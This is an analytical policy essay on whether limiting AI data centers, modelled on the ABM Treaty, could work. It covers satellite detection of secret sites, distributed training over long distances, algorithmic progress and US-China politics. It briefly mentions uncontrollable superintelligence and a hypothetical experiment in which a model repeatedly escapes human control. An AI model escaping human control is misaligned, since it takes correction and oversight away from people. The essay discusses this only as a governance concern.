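One method may find a site that another misses. If three independent methods each had a 40 percent chance of finding a site, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 78 percent. Real methods are not independent, though. A small site uses less power, needs fewer workers and has cooling equipment that is more ordinary, so every method is less likely to find it. Combining methods therefore helps most with large sites, which are already the easiest to find.

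The combination would work better if inspectors could visit suspicious places. Satellite images that narrowed a search to 50 buildings would be very useful to inspectors with the right to enter all 50.

"Plan A," by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to monitor nearly all AI chips. In July 2026, the group published an estimate that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group gave that range an 80 percent chance of being right, according to a comment quoting it under *Additional research for Plan A*.

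Other accounts of the plan give similar figures. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, says the two governments could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. A summary by Rodriguez and Cox says about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare. Epoch's 15 percent is compatible with these figures because it measures the share that outsiders have already matched to particular sites. But the figures for Plan A are judgments built into a model, and the project's members admit that they had different intuitions about secret programs.

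Even a small percentage can be a lot of chips. The project's median estimate for a secret program is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations, roughly 5,000 times the MIRI limit. Plan A could tolerate this because it expects a secret program of that size to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, while the monitored projects keep advancing. The MIRI draft tries to stop progress altogether, so it can tolerate far fewer missing chips.

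Much smaller sites could also break the draft's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think the smallest site that satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, those chips would reach the limit in about three days. A site with 1,000 would take 29 days at the same speed, and satellites would probably miss it.

### The comparison with Moscow

The work of the CIA's photo interpreters around Moscow gives some numbers to set against these:

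| | Moscow missile defenses | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Construction time | More than five years for the Pushkino radar, which was still unfinished in 1983 | Usually 18 to 30 months from plan to opening |
| Delay before detection | Up to 4 months to notice new silos, and 26 months to identify the radar | Unknown for a secret site |
| Size | About 22,500 square meters for the radar building | 100,000 square meters at Ajman, but about 2,000 for a 10-megawatt site |
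| Legal lookalikes | Very few for launch silos | Hundreds of data centers above 10 megawatts |

If analysts took 26 months to identify a data center, it might already be open. They would probably identify a large one faster, because they now have many data centers for comparison. For a site the size of Ajman, a delay of a few months is a more plausible guess. A picture from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows early work there. But it shows only two fenced construction yards and some storage units, and the analyst who studied it already knew what Khazna would build.

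A delay in detection is also more serious than it was around Moscow, where new silos were still years from working, because a data center can complete a banned training run within weeks of opening.

### What a blind trial could show

Much of this uncertainty comes from testing analysts on sites they already knew about. A government could run a fairer test on its own territory, where it can require owners to say what their buildings contain. It would choose a region, keep the list of data centers to itself, and ask analysts to find them all and identify which ones hold AI chips. The region should include warehouses, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers. The government would then record how many AI sites of each size the analysts found, how many other buildings they wrongly flagged, and how long after the start of construction they noticed each site. Repeating the search with electricity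 and sales records would show how much those records help.

The trial would need many sites. If analysts found all 10 sites of a certain size, they could still be missing up to a quarter of sites that size elsewhere, at 95 percent confidence. They would have to find 59 out of 59 to show that they miss fewer than one in 20. Clymer's four small sites are also too few to show that a classifier does badly on small sites, because one that finds half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

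Analysts who can find ordinary data centers might still miss a hidden one. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade the monitoring. Governments could run these in private to avoid teaching anyone how to cheat. The evading team would need real buildings and a government's resources, because a treaty's monitors would be looking for data centers hidden by a government rather than ones a company had announced in press releases.

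## Would fewer sites limit what can be trained?

Suppose monitors could find every large data center, and two rival governments agreed to keep only two each. Both governments could still train frontier models, because a single large site already has enough chips to train one.

Unlike an interceptor, a trained model can be useful far from the site that produced it, because it is a file of numbers. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has two trillion of these numbers, called parameters. At two bytes each, they take up four terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under an hour.

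Running the copy still takes chips, but far fewer than training did. If engineers compressed each parameter to half a byte, Behemoth would take up one terabyte. That would fit in the memory of a cluster small enough to fall outside the MIRI draft's rules.

### One site is enough for a frontier model

Some arithmetic shows how much one site can do. In September 2026 the largest site on Epoch's list was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Assume that each H100-equivalent needs 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and networking, and that the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed:

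946 megawatts ÷ 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 730,000 H100-equivalents

730,000 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10^20 operations per second

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 2.9 × 10^20 operations per second ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or 20 days

The 5 × 10^26 FLOP figure is a rough estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It follows from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which describes a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4's.

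New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has since become the largest site, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Under the same assumptions, it would have 800,000 H100-equivalents, and the time would fall to 18 days. It would pass the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, 10^24 FLOP, in less than an hour.

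These results don't depend much on the exact inputs. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which would put New Carlisle's training time between 13 and 25 days. The assumption of 1.3 kilowatts looks reasonable, since Epoch separately projected about 820,000 H100-equivalents for the site by June 2026. The calculation assumes that the owner gives the whole site to one training run, and many owners divide their sites among several jobs. But a quarter of New Carlisle could do the work in about ten weeks.

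A two-site cap would therefore not stop a country from training another Grok 4. But if the United States kept only New Carlisle and Colossus 2, it would at first lose most of the computing that companies use to answer customers' questions and run experiments. Epoch's projections for the two sites add up to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the 20.2 million that companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

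Owners would then have a strong incentive to move chips into the permitted sites and enlarge those sites. They are already building larger sites without that incentive. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. At 40 percent of top speed, Hyperion could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, or 26 times the number used to train Grok 4.

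A site cap might eventually limit training, because it is hard to supply several gigawatts to one place. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has said that some places could readily supply one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), but that five would "take some work". The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. Epoch forecasts that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Two sites the size of Fairwater would have about 4.5 gigawatts, so a two-site cap could start to limit the largest runs around the end of the decade.

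Capping the number of sites would limit training only until somebody brought more power to a permitted site. The developer Crusoe says its 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming is designed to grow to 10 gigawatts. A government that wanted a dependable limit would also have to cap the power at each site, as the ABM Treaty capped interceptors at 100 per site.

### Training one model in several places

Limiting the size of each site but not the number of sites would not work either, because developers can train one model on chips in several places. They have commercial reasons to do so, since one location may not have enough electricity and a very large cluster loses a lot of time to broken equipment.

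The usual method is data parallelism. Each site gets its own copy of the model and a share of the next batch of training data, then computes how that data would change each parameter. The sites exchange these changes, average them, and apply the average to every copy before starting the next batch.

Distance slows this down because a signal in optical fiber takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer, so 1,000 kilometers adds at least five milliseconds each way. The sites also have to send a great deal of data after every batch, which takes time even over a short connection.

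Meta's engineers have come closest to doing this at frontier scale. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building but trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips spread over several buildings. The connections between buildings could carry only a third to an eighth of the traffic that the chips could produce if they all sent data at once. That was enough because the engineers kept the work that needed the most communication inside each building, so only 11.3 percent of the traffic went between buildings. The paper describes chip utilization as high but doesn't give a figure.

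Meta's buildings were fairly close together, at the lower end of a range from tens of kilometers to about a hundred. Whether they count as several sites depends on the definition. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center. The ABM Treaty defined a deployment area as a circle 300 kilometers across, so all of Meta's buildings could probably have belonged to one site under that definition.

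Meta now wants to train on millions of chips in regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. It has tested longer distances only on a small scale or in simulations. Its engineers put up to 500 kilometers of fiber on spools between clusters, trained models of 17 billion and 40 billion parameters, and simulated a job with 100,000 chips. They found that the best way to divide the work depends on the model:

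- For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, data parallelism worked better between buildings.
- A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters at a time, but data parallelism has to exchange changes to all of them. With many experts, it was better to put different layers of the model in different buildings and pass intermediate results between them.

Choosing the best arrangement made training up to 38 percent faster than the best existing method. Even results from a year or two ago may therefore understate what engineers can now do over long distances.

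The clearest measurement over a long distance comes from Nvidia. In 2025 it trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first at one data center and then split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are about 1,000 kilometers apart, with a signal round trip of 21 milliseconds. Splitting the work kept more than 96 percent of the original speed, and the chips achieved 49 percent of their theoretical maximum instead of 51. Nvidia sells the chips and provides the software, so it had an interest in a good result. The test was also small, and its chip count was less than half a percent of New Carlisle's total in H100-equivalents.

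### Links between campuses

Microsoft has built a network for training at a much larger scale. According to GeekWire, the company announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, so that a single training job could use both. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the connection uses dedicated fiber-optic cables, some new and some that the company had bought years earlier. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company linked the sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space at any one facility.

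Epoch AI's 2026 estimates and projections put the two campuses' combined capacity at almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than that of Colossus 2. But an announcement about a network is weaker evidence than a measured training run. Epoch AI says clusters covering several campuses are still uncommon, and developers have demonstrated them only below frontier scale.

Epoch AI has also analyzed whether a much larger network could train a model. Its hypothetical network would use 4,800 kilometers of fiber to connect 23 data centers near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. The data centers would have a total capacity of 10 gigawatts and would train a model with 72 trillion parameters.

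To finish training in 100 days, the network would have to process a batch of data every 4.8 seconds. Sending the updates around the network would take about 220 milliseconds, only 24 of which are due to the length of the fiber. Even if the chips sat idle during each transfer, training would take at most five days longer. The connections would need about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch estimates that they would add less than 1 percent to the construction cost.

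Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch expects companies to prefer large campuses as long as they can find enough power. A network can break in more places, and its owner needs permits in many states. A new training method could also require more communication than the network can handle.

### Training with much less communication

Google researchers have developed a method that needs far smaller connections. It is called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before comparing results with the others:

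average change = average over all sites of (shared value − site's new value)

new shared value = shared value − step size × average change

Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0, and after a period of separate training it is 4.6 at one site and 4.8 at the other. It fell by 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.3. A step size of 1 gives a new shared value of 4.7, the average of the two sites' values. The researchers got better models by also carrying over some momentum from earlier changes.

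*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which sites don't have to wait for each other. It divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece after each step, while the chips keep working. If a site is slow or breaks down, the others continue without it and bring it up to date later.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a test of this on a model with 12 billion parameters, using eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The connections carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what ordinary links between data centers can provide. Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data center. Conventional data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but the paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning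 a large run would arrange better connections in advance.

The new method is fast, and the models it produces are nearly as good as conventionally trained ones. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, they scored 64.1 percent on average, against 64.4 percent for conventional training. The largest published quality comparison used a 5-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for that run, or about one 17,000th of the figure for Grok 4. Quality fell slightly with 16 groups of chips, though the researchers expect larger models to be less affected.

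Other researchers are working at a still smaller scale. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lets the sites' copies of the model differ slightly, so chips spend less time waiting, but it was tested only up to about a billion parameters. Volunteers and small companies also train models over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI finds that these projects are growing about 20-fold a year but doubts they will reach frontier amounts of compute this decade.

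| Project | Largest test | Distance | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 | More than 100,000 chips | Buildings probably tens of kilometers apart | No figure published |
| Nvidia | 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips | About 1,000 km | More than 96 percent |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion parameters | Four U.S. regions | About the same |
| Epoch AI's design | 72 trillion parameters, on paper only | 4,800 km of fiber | At least 95 percent |

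Engineers have trained models at large scale over short distances, but the published long-distance runs have all been small. There is no obvious physical barrier to a frontier-scale run over a long distance, and Microsoft's investment suggests that it expects such runs to work.

If training can be split between distant sites with little loss of speed, two permitted sites would amount to one large site. At Nvidia's 96 percent efficiency, two areas with 100,000 H100-equivalents each could train a model about as fast as a single site with 192,000. A rule like the ABM Treaty's minimum distance between deployment areas would not prevent this, since Nvidia's two data centers were about as far apart as the treaty required the edges of those areas to be. A cap on AI would therefore have to limit a country's total computing capacity, and the number of sites would matter mainly for inspections.

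### Better chips and better algorithms

Even a limit on total capacity would weaken over time. A limit set in megawatts would weaken fastest, because chips keep becoming more efficient. Epoch's figures imply about 800 H100-equivalents per megawatt at New Carlisle, about 1,200 at Colossus 2 and about 2,300 at Hyperion in 2028. If those projections are right, Hyperion will have almost three times New Carlisle's computing power per megawatt.

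A limit in H100-equivalents would account for faster chips, much like the limit of 100 interceptors, which remained largely effective even though the treaty let each side modernize. But the parties would first have to agree on how to measure a chip's speed, as American and Soviet negotiators had to do for the strength of radars. A chip performs more operations per second when it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch uses the chips' speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 of these operations per second, twice its speed with the 16-bit numbers used in the calculations above. If a future chip did most of its work with 4-bit numbers, an 8-bit measure could understate its speed.

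Counting hardware does not account for better algorithms, which let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. MIRI's researchers assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar estimate, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be between five and 14 months, which means a reduction by a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 each year. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out many later improvements in teaching models to follow instructions and solve problems.

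The table shows what these rates would do to a fixed cap over three years. It assumes that chips become 1.6 times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart give:

| The cap counts | What can still improve | Growth in effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | Chips and algorithms | About 110 times (range 24 to 600) |
| H100-equivalents | Algorithms | About 27 times (range 6 to 150) |

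To keep the best models from improving, governments would have to lower the cap as algorithms got better. If the cap fell by a factor of three each year, a country that started with 200,000 H100-equivalents could have fewer than 7,500 after three years. The ABM Treaty never required comparable reductions from either side. Owners would have to keep removing chips that they had paid for and that were running services for the public.

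A cap might slow the erosion, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. With less hardware, they would run fewer and smaller experiments. But they would also have a stronger reason to look for algorithms that need less computing power, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### More compute while a model runs

Developers can also get better results from a trained model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem several times. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 10 percent of its attempts, and an automatic test can identify a correct program. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, but each problem takes 20 times as much compute.

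Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The method also works less well where a correct answer is hard to recognize, as in legal advice or long-term planning. Still, a limit on the size of training runs would not affect this kind of improvement.

A limit on total hardware would at least make owners choose how to use their chips. Chips making 20 attempts at one problem can't serve 20 other customers or train the next model at the same time. But owners could still give a few important problems an enormous amount of compute.

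Running a model can also help train the next one. The model attempts practice problems, and the developer uses the successful attempts as training data. Epoch expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt project to go to this work, which is easier to spread over many sites than ordinary training. The sites don't have to exchange updates after every batch, so they can use slower connections.

### Measurements that would settle the question

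Three sets of measurements would resolve much of this uncertainty.

The first experiment would compare training at one site with training at several, using the same model, data and number of chips. Nvidia has measured the effect on speed and Google the effect on quality, but both worked far below frontier scale. Researchers could repeat the comparison at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, with sites 100 and 1,000 kilometers apart, to see whether the losses from splitting the work grow. If those losses stayed below 5 percent, a limit on the number of sites would add almost nothing to a limit on total chips. If they reached 50 percent, limiting the size of each site would hold back the largest runs even if a country had many sites.

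The second would track algorithms under a fixed hardware limit. Each year, a team would use the same chips to train a model to the same level on private tests, and record the compute used. The tests would have to stay private so that developers couldn't train for them. The team should repeat the exercise with a small cluster and a large one, since a method that saves a lot of compute in large models may save little in small ones.

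The third would measure how far compute spent on running a model can replace compute spent on training it. Researchers could train one kind of model at several sizes, give each a range of compute per problem, and record which combinations reach the same score. If a model trained on a tenth of the compute could match another's score by using 10 times as much per problem, its owner could compensate for the smaller training run on the problems that mattered most. If it needed 10,000 times as much, a limit on training would be much harder to offset.

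## Would governments accept a limit on sites?

Even if a limit on data centers worked technically, two governments would have to be willing to sign it. Each side gave up little under the ABM Treaty's limits, especially after 1974, but a data center limit would require governments to give up much more. The country with the most computing power would lose the most.

### What each side would give up

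The 1974 protocol took away one permitted site from each country, but Congress would not pay for the American site and the Soviet Union had not started building its own. Both countries also had reason to doubt that their remaining defenses could stop a large attack. When Congress closed Grand Forks, nearby towns suffered, but no business lost a service it was using.

AI data centers earn money from customers, and their owners are building more as fast as they can. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Some of that pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary servers, but the total is nearly 20 times what the system at Grand Forks cost over several years (almost $6 billion, or somewhat under $40 billion in today's prices).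 Some analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend more than a trillion dollars by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

Private ownership would also make closures harder. Congress could shut Grand Forks by refusing to fund it, but closing a company's data center would probably take a new law, and the owner would demand compensation.

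Public opposition to data centers could make the US government more willing to accept a limit. Many Americans don't want data centers near them because of their effects on electricity prices, water and land. Brookings reports that some counties have moratoriums on new ones and that bipartisan bills for statewide bans are advancing. Public opposition also helped stop the Washington missile defense site. So far, though, local bans mostly encourage companies to build elsewhere, including abroad.

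The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an equal limit. Suppose country A has 10 million AI chips and country B has one million. If both accept a cap of one million, A gives up nine million chips and B gives up none. If both cut their chips in half, A keeps its ten-to-one lead and B has agreed to stay behind. Equal numbers were easier to accept in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both far below the treaty's limits.

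### Fear of losing control and the value of a lead

Governments might still accept these costs if they were frightened enough. Scher argues that an uncontrollable superintelligence would also kill its builders. Leaders who believed this would want to stop even if they were ahead, provided the other side stopped too.

Leaders who think they can control their own system, however, have a reason to refuse a limit on sites. The first country to build a much more capable AI might use it to improve its weapons, its economy and its next AI, and its rivals might never catch up. If the front-runner accepted a limit, it would give up its best chance of a lasting advantage.

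A simple calculation shows how these two considerations trade off. Suppose a lasting lead is worth 100 to a country, falling permanently behind is worth −100, and losing control of AI is worth −1,000. An agreement is worth −10, because it costs some useful computing and the other side might cheat. If a country has a 70 percent chance of winning the race, and the race has a chance *p* of ending in a loss of control, then:

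value of racing = (1 − *p*) × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100) − *p* × 1,000 = 40 − 1,040*p*

The country should prefer the agreement if racing is worth less than −10 to it, which happens when *p* is above about 5 percent. Its rival, with a 30 percent chance of winning, should prefer the agreement even if *p* is zero, because racing would then be worth −40 to it. If the two were evenly matched, both would prefer the agreement once *p* was above 1 percent.

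The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. The country that is behind has a reason to want a limit whether or not it fears AI, so the front-runner has reason to distrust its warnings. The front-runner has to believe in the danger to want a limit, and it becomes easier to persuade as its lead shrinks.

American officials currently say that the United States has a large lead in AI and that the danger is small. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US relations with China, said on November 20, 2026, that American AI companies' "substantial lead" was the best protection against foreign AI. He called the companies "our shield", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He was referring partly to cyberattacks, which he expects the best American models to defend against.

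Bessent's argument is serious, because a country that gave up its best models could be defenseless against an attacker that had secretly kept improving its own. But Chinese officials could make the same argument for catching up. If both governments think safety requires being ahead, at least one will always feel unsafe. Henry Kissinger reasoned similarly about missile defense in 1969, three years before he defended the ABM Treaty.

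Whether the United States would accept a limit also depends on how far ahead it is. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), the technology writer Charles Ferguson says China's AI industry as a whole is approaching parity. Both could be right, since good engineers can partly make up for worse chips. If Ferguson is right, the United States has less to lose from a limit than its officials suggest.

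Ferguson nonetheless thinks that AI arms control is unwise and unlikely to succeed. He argues that it would need every country to comply, and that governments could easily hide or falsify software and training data. His argument is stronger for AI weapons such as drones, whose parts and models are already widely available, than for frontier data centers, which need huge numbers of chips from very few factories. The United States and China could limit frontier data centers for a while without every other country's consent, though they would need wider support as others caught up.

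### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

A limit on sites would also make each remaining site a more valuable target. This worry was mostly theoretical until March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's cloud computing data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign against it.

According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed that the strikes had damaged buildings and interrupted their power. Fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps later published a list of further targets, including dozens of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies (Balents, 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now.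 The Policy Isn't Ready*).

The strikes are good evidence that fairly cheap weapons can put a data center out of action. An attacker doesn't have to destroy the chips, because a site also stops working without its transformers, generators or cooling. Owners can strengthen buildings, put them underground, jam drones or install air defenses. Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may not stop a long series of drone attacks, or protect the power supply outside the fence. (Google's charitable arm helps to fund the Brookings project, and Google owns many data centers.)

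We can learn less from the strikes about a war between the United States and China. The sites in the Gulf were within easy reach of Iranian drones, and Iran has no nuclear weapons. China would have to strike from much farther away to hit a data center in Wisconsin, and doing so could start a nuclear war.

### Whether to spread data centers out

Natalie Balents, who used to work for the State Department, concludes that the United States should spread out its military computing. She points to the Pentagon's next cloud contract, which will extend AI to places where an enemy may disrupt communications, so that the armed forces don't depend on a handful of fixed sites. She also worries about northern Virginia, where three counties have more than 300 data centers close to the Pentagon and the CIA.

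Suppose an enemy can disable two of a country's AI sites. The country would lose 10 percent of its AI chips if they were spread evenly over 20 sites, but all of them if they were at only two permitted sites. It could keep copies of its AI models elsewhere, but it would have few if any chips left to run them on. Spreading chips out is also less of a drawback than it once was, because developers can now split some training between distant sites.

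Some people see the vulnerability of a few large sites as an advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence that depends on each country being able to sabotage its rivals' AI projects. With a limit on sites, a country that caught its rival running a secret data center could threaten the rival's declared ones, and so its whole legal AI industry, even if it didn't know exactly where the secret one was.

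The threat might be hard to believe, because a government would have to be willing to attack a nuclear-armed country over a data center, and to cut off companies and hospitals that relied on the declared sites. Cyberattacks would be less dangerous than missiles, but the victim could recover from them sooner.

Vulnerability would also give honest governments a reason to cheat. A country that could lose all its AI in one night would want a secret reserve, even if it did not plan to break the limits on training. Its rival could not tell that reserve from the start of a secret race. A better arrangement might limit total computing power and let each country divide it among a moderate number of declared sites. That would be safer for the owners, though inspectors would have more places to visit.

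If the agreement were enforced by keeping data centers vulnerable to attack, the two sides would also need to limit defenses around them, because a country that protected its own sites well could cheat with less fear of punishment. Balents, however, thinks the Pentagon should protect AI data centers by applying the thinking behind Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense.

An agreement would also need to cover sites in third countries, as the ABM Treaty did by banning deployment abroad. Otherwise, the United States could put extra data centers in places such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with which Trump announced agreements in May 2025.

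### Where the American government stands

The American government opposes binding limits on AI. On September 26, 2026, President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and the Associated Press. Three days later, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures would limit how many data centers a company builds. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

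Trump repeated his position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on November 19. He called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and said the United States would not allow anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But Fox News reported the same day that Trump had said both he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules rather than international ones. Either way, he sees so little danger in AI that he is unlikely to give up data centers.

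His administration does want to limit China's computing power. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. For Washington, export controls have a great advantage over a treaty because they restrict only the other side.

Some heads of AI companies are more worried. On September 12, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

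Some of their employees have gone further. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

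These statements matter because they come from people who profit from AI. But a company can support a slower pace and still want more data centers, since it also needs chips to serve its customers and test its models for safety. Amodei's three steps do not include a limit on sites.

Congress may become more sympathetic. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, responded to Wang's essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But she is one of 435 members, and a treaty would need a president willing to negotiate it and approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

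### Where China stands, and the new dialogue

China's government talks more warmly about international rules, but its stated aims don't fit easily with a limit on sites either. On September 28 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi has offered to help developing countries build their own AI, and warned in July that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". A deal between the two leading powers to restrict large data centers could look like an attempt to keep other countries from developing AI.

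The two governments are at least talking about AI. In mid-September Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. On September 24 China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The following day the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the United States promised another exchange "by November" and China promised one in November.

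It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On November 10 Bessent said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. But neither the official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), nor reports of what Bessent said afterward mention a session of the dialogue.

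Bessent did announce one result, an agreement between Trump and Xi that AI should not take major military actions without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. Like the 1974 protocol, the promise rules out something neither government had shown any wish to do, in this case handing such decisions to a machine. It would also be very hard to check, and it doesn't require either country to give up any chips.

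### What would make a limit negotiable

The most important change would be in how American leaders see their own data centers. As long as they think more computing makes the country safer, they will regard a limit as a sacrifice. To accept one, they would have to conclude that the next generation of American models could endanger Americans even if China never caught up.

An accident might convince governments to accept a limit. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking to VOA about military AI, predicted that deadly mistakes would continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". A less harmful way to convince them would be a test result that both governments trusted, such as a model repeatedly escaping human control in experiments that American and Chinese researchers had each run. The planned exchanges on testing could help produce such a result, if they happen.

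China would also have to accept a specific limit and let foreign inspectors into its data centers, despite the risk of espionage. Chinese leaders would probably want something in return, much as the Americans wanted limits on Soviet submarines in 1972. Ferguson rejects proposals to trade American export controls for a safety treaty. That offer may be losing value. Bessent said China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a license, because it is trying to develop its own.

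A limit on data centers that don't exist yet would be easier to negotiate than one that closed working sites. Most of what the ABM Treaty ruled out existed only as plans. Two governments could likewise agree not to build any site above, say, five gigawatts, which is larger than any now running. Companies would object less to losing a future project than to closing a data center that customers already use. But they are already planning sites of that size, and each one they start will give its owner, and the government that taxes it, another reason to oppose the limit.
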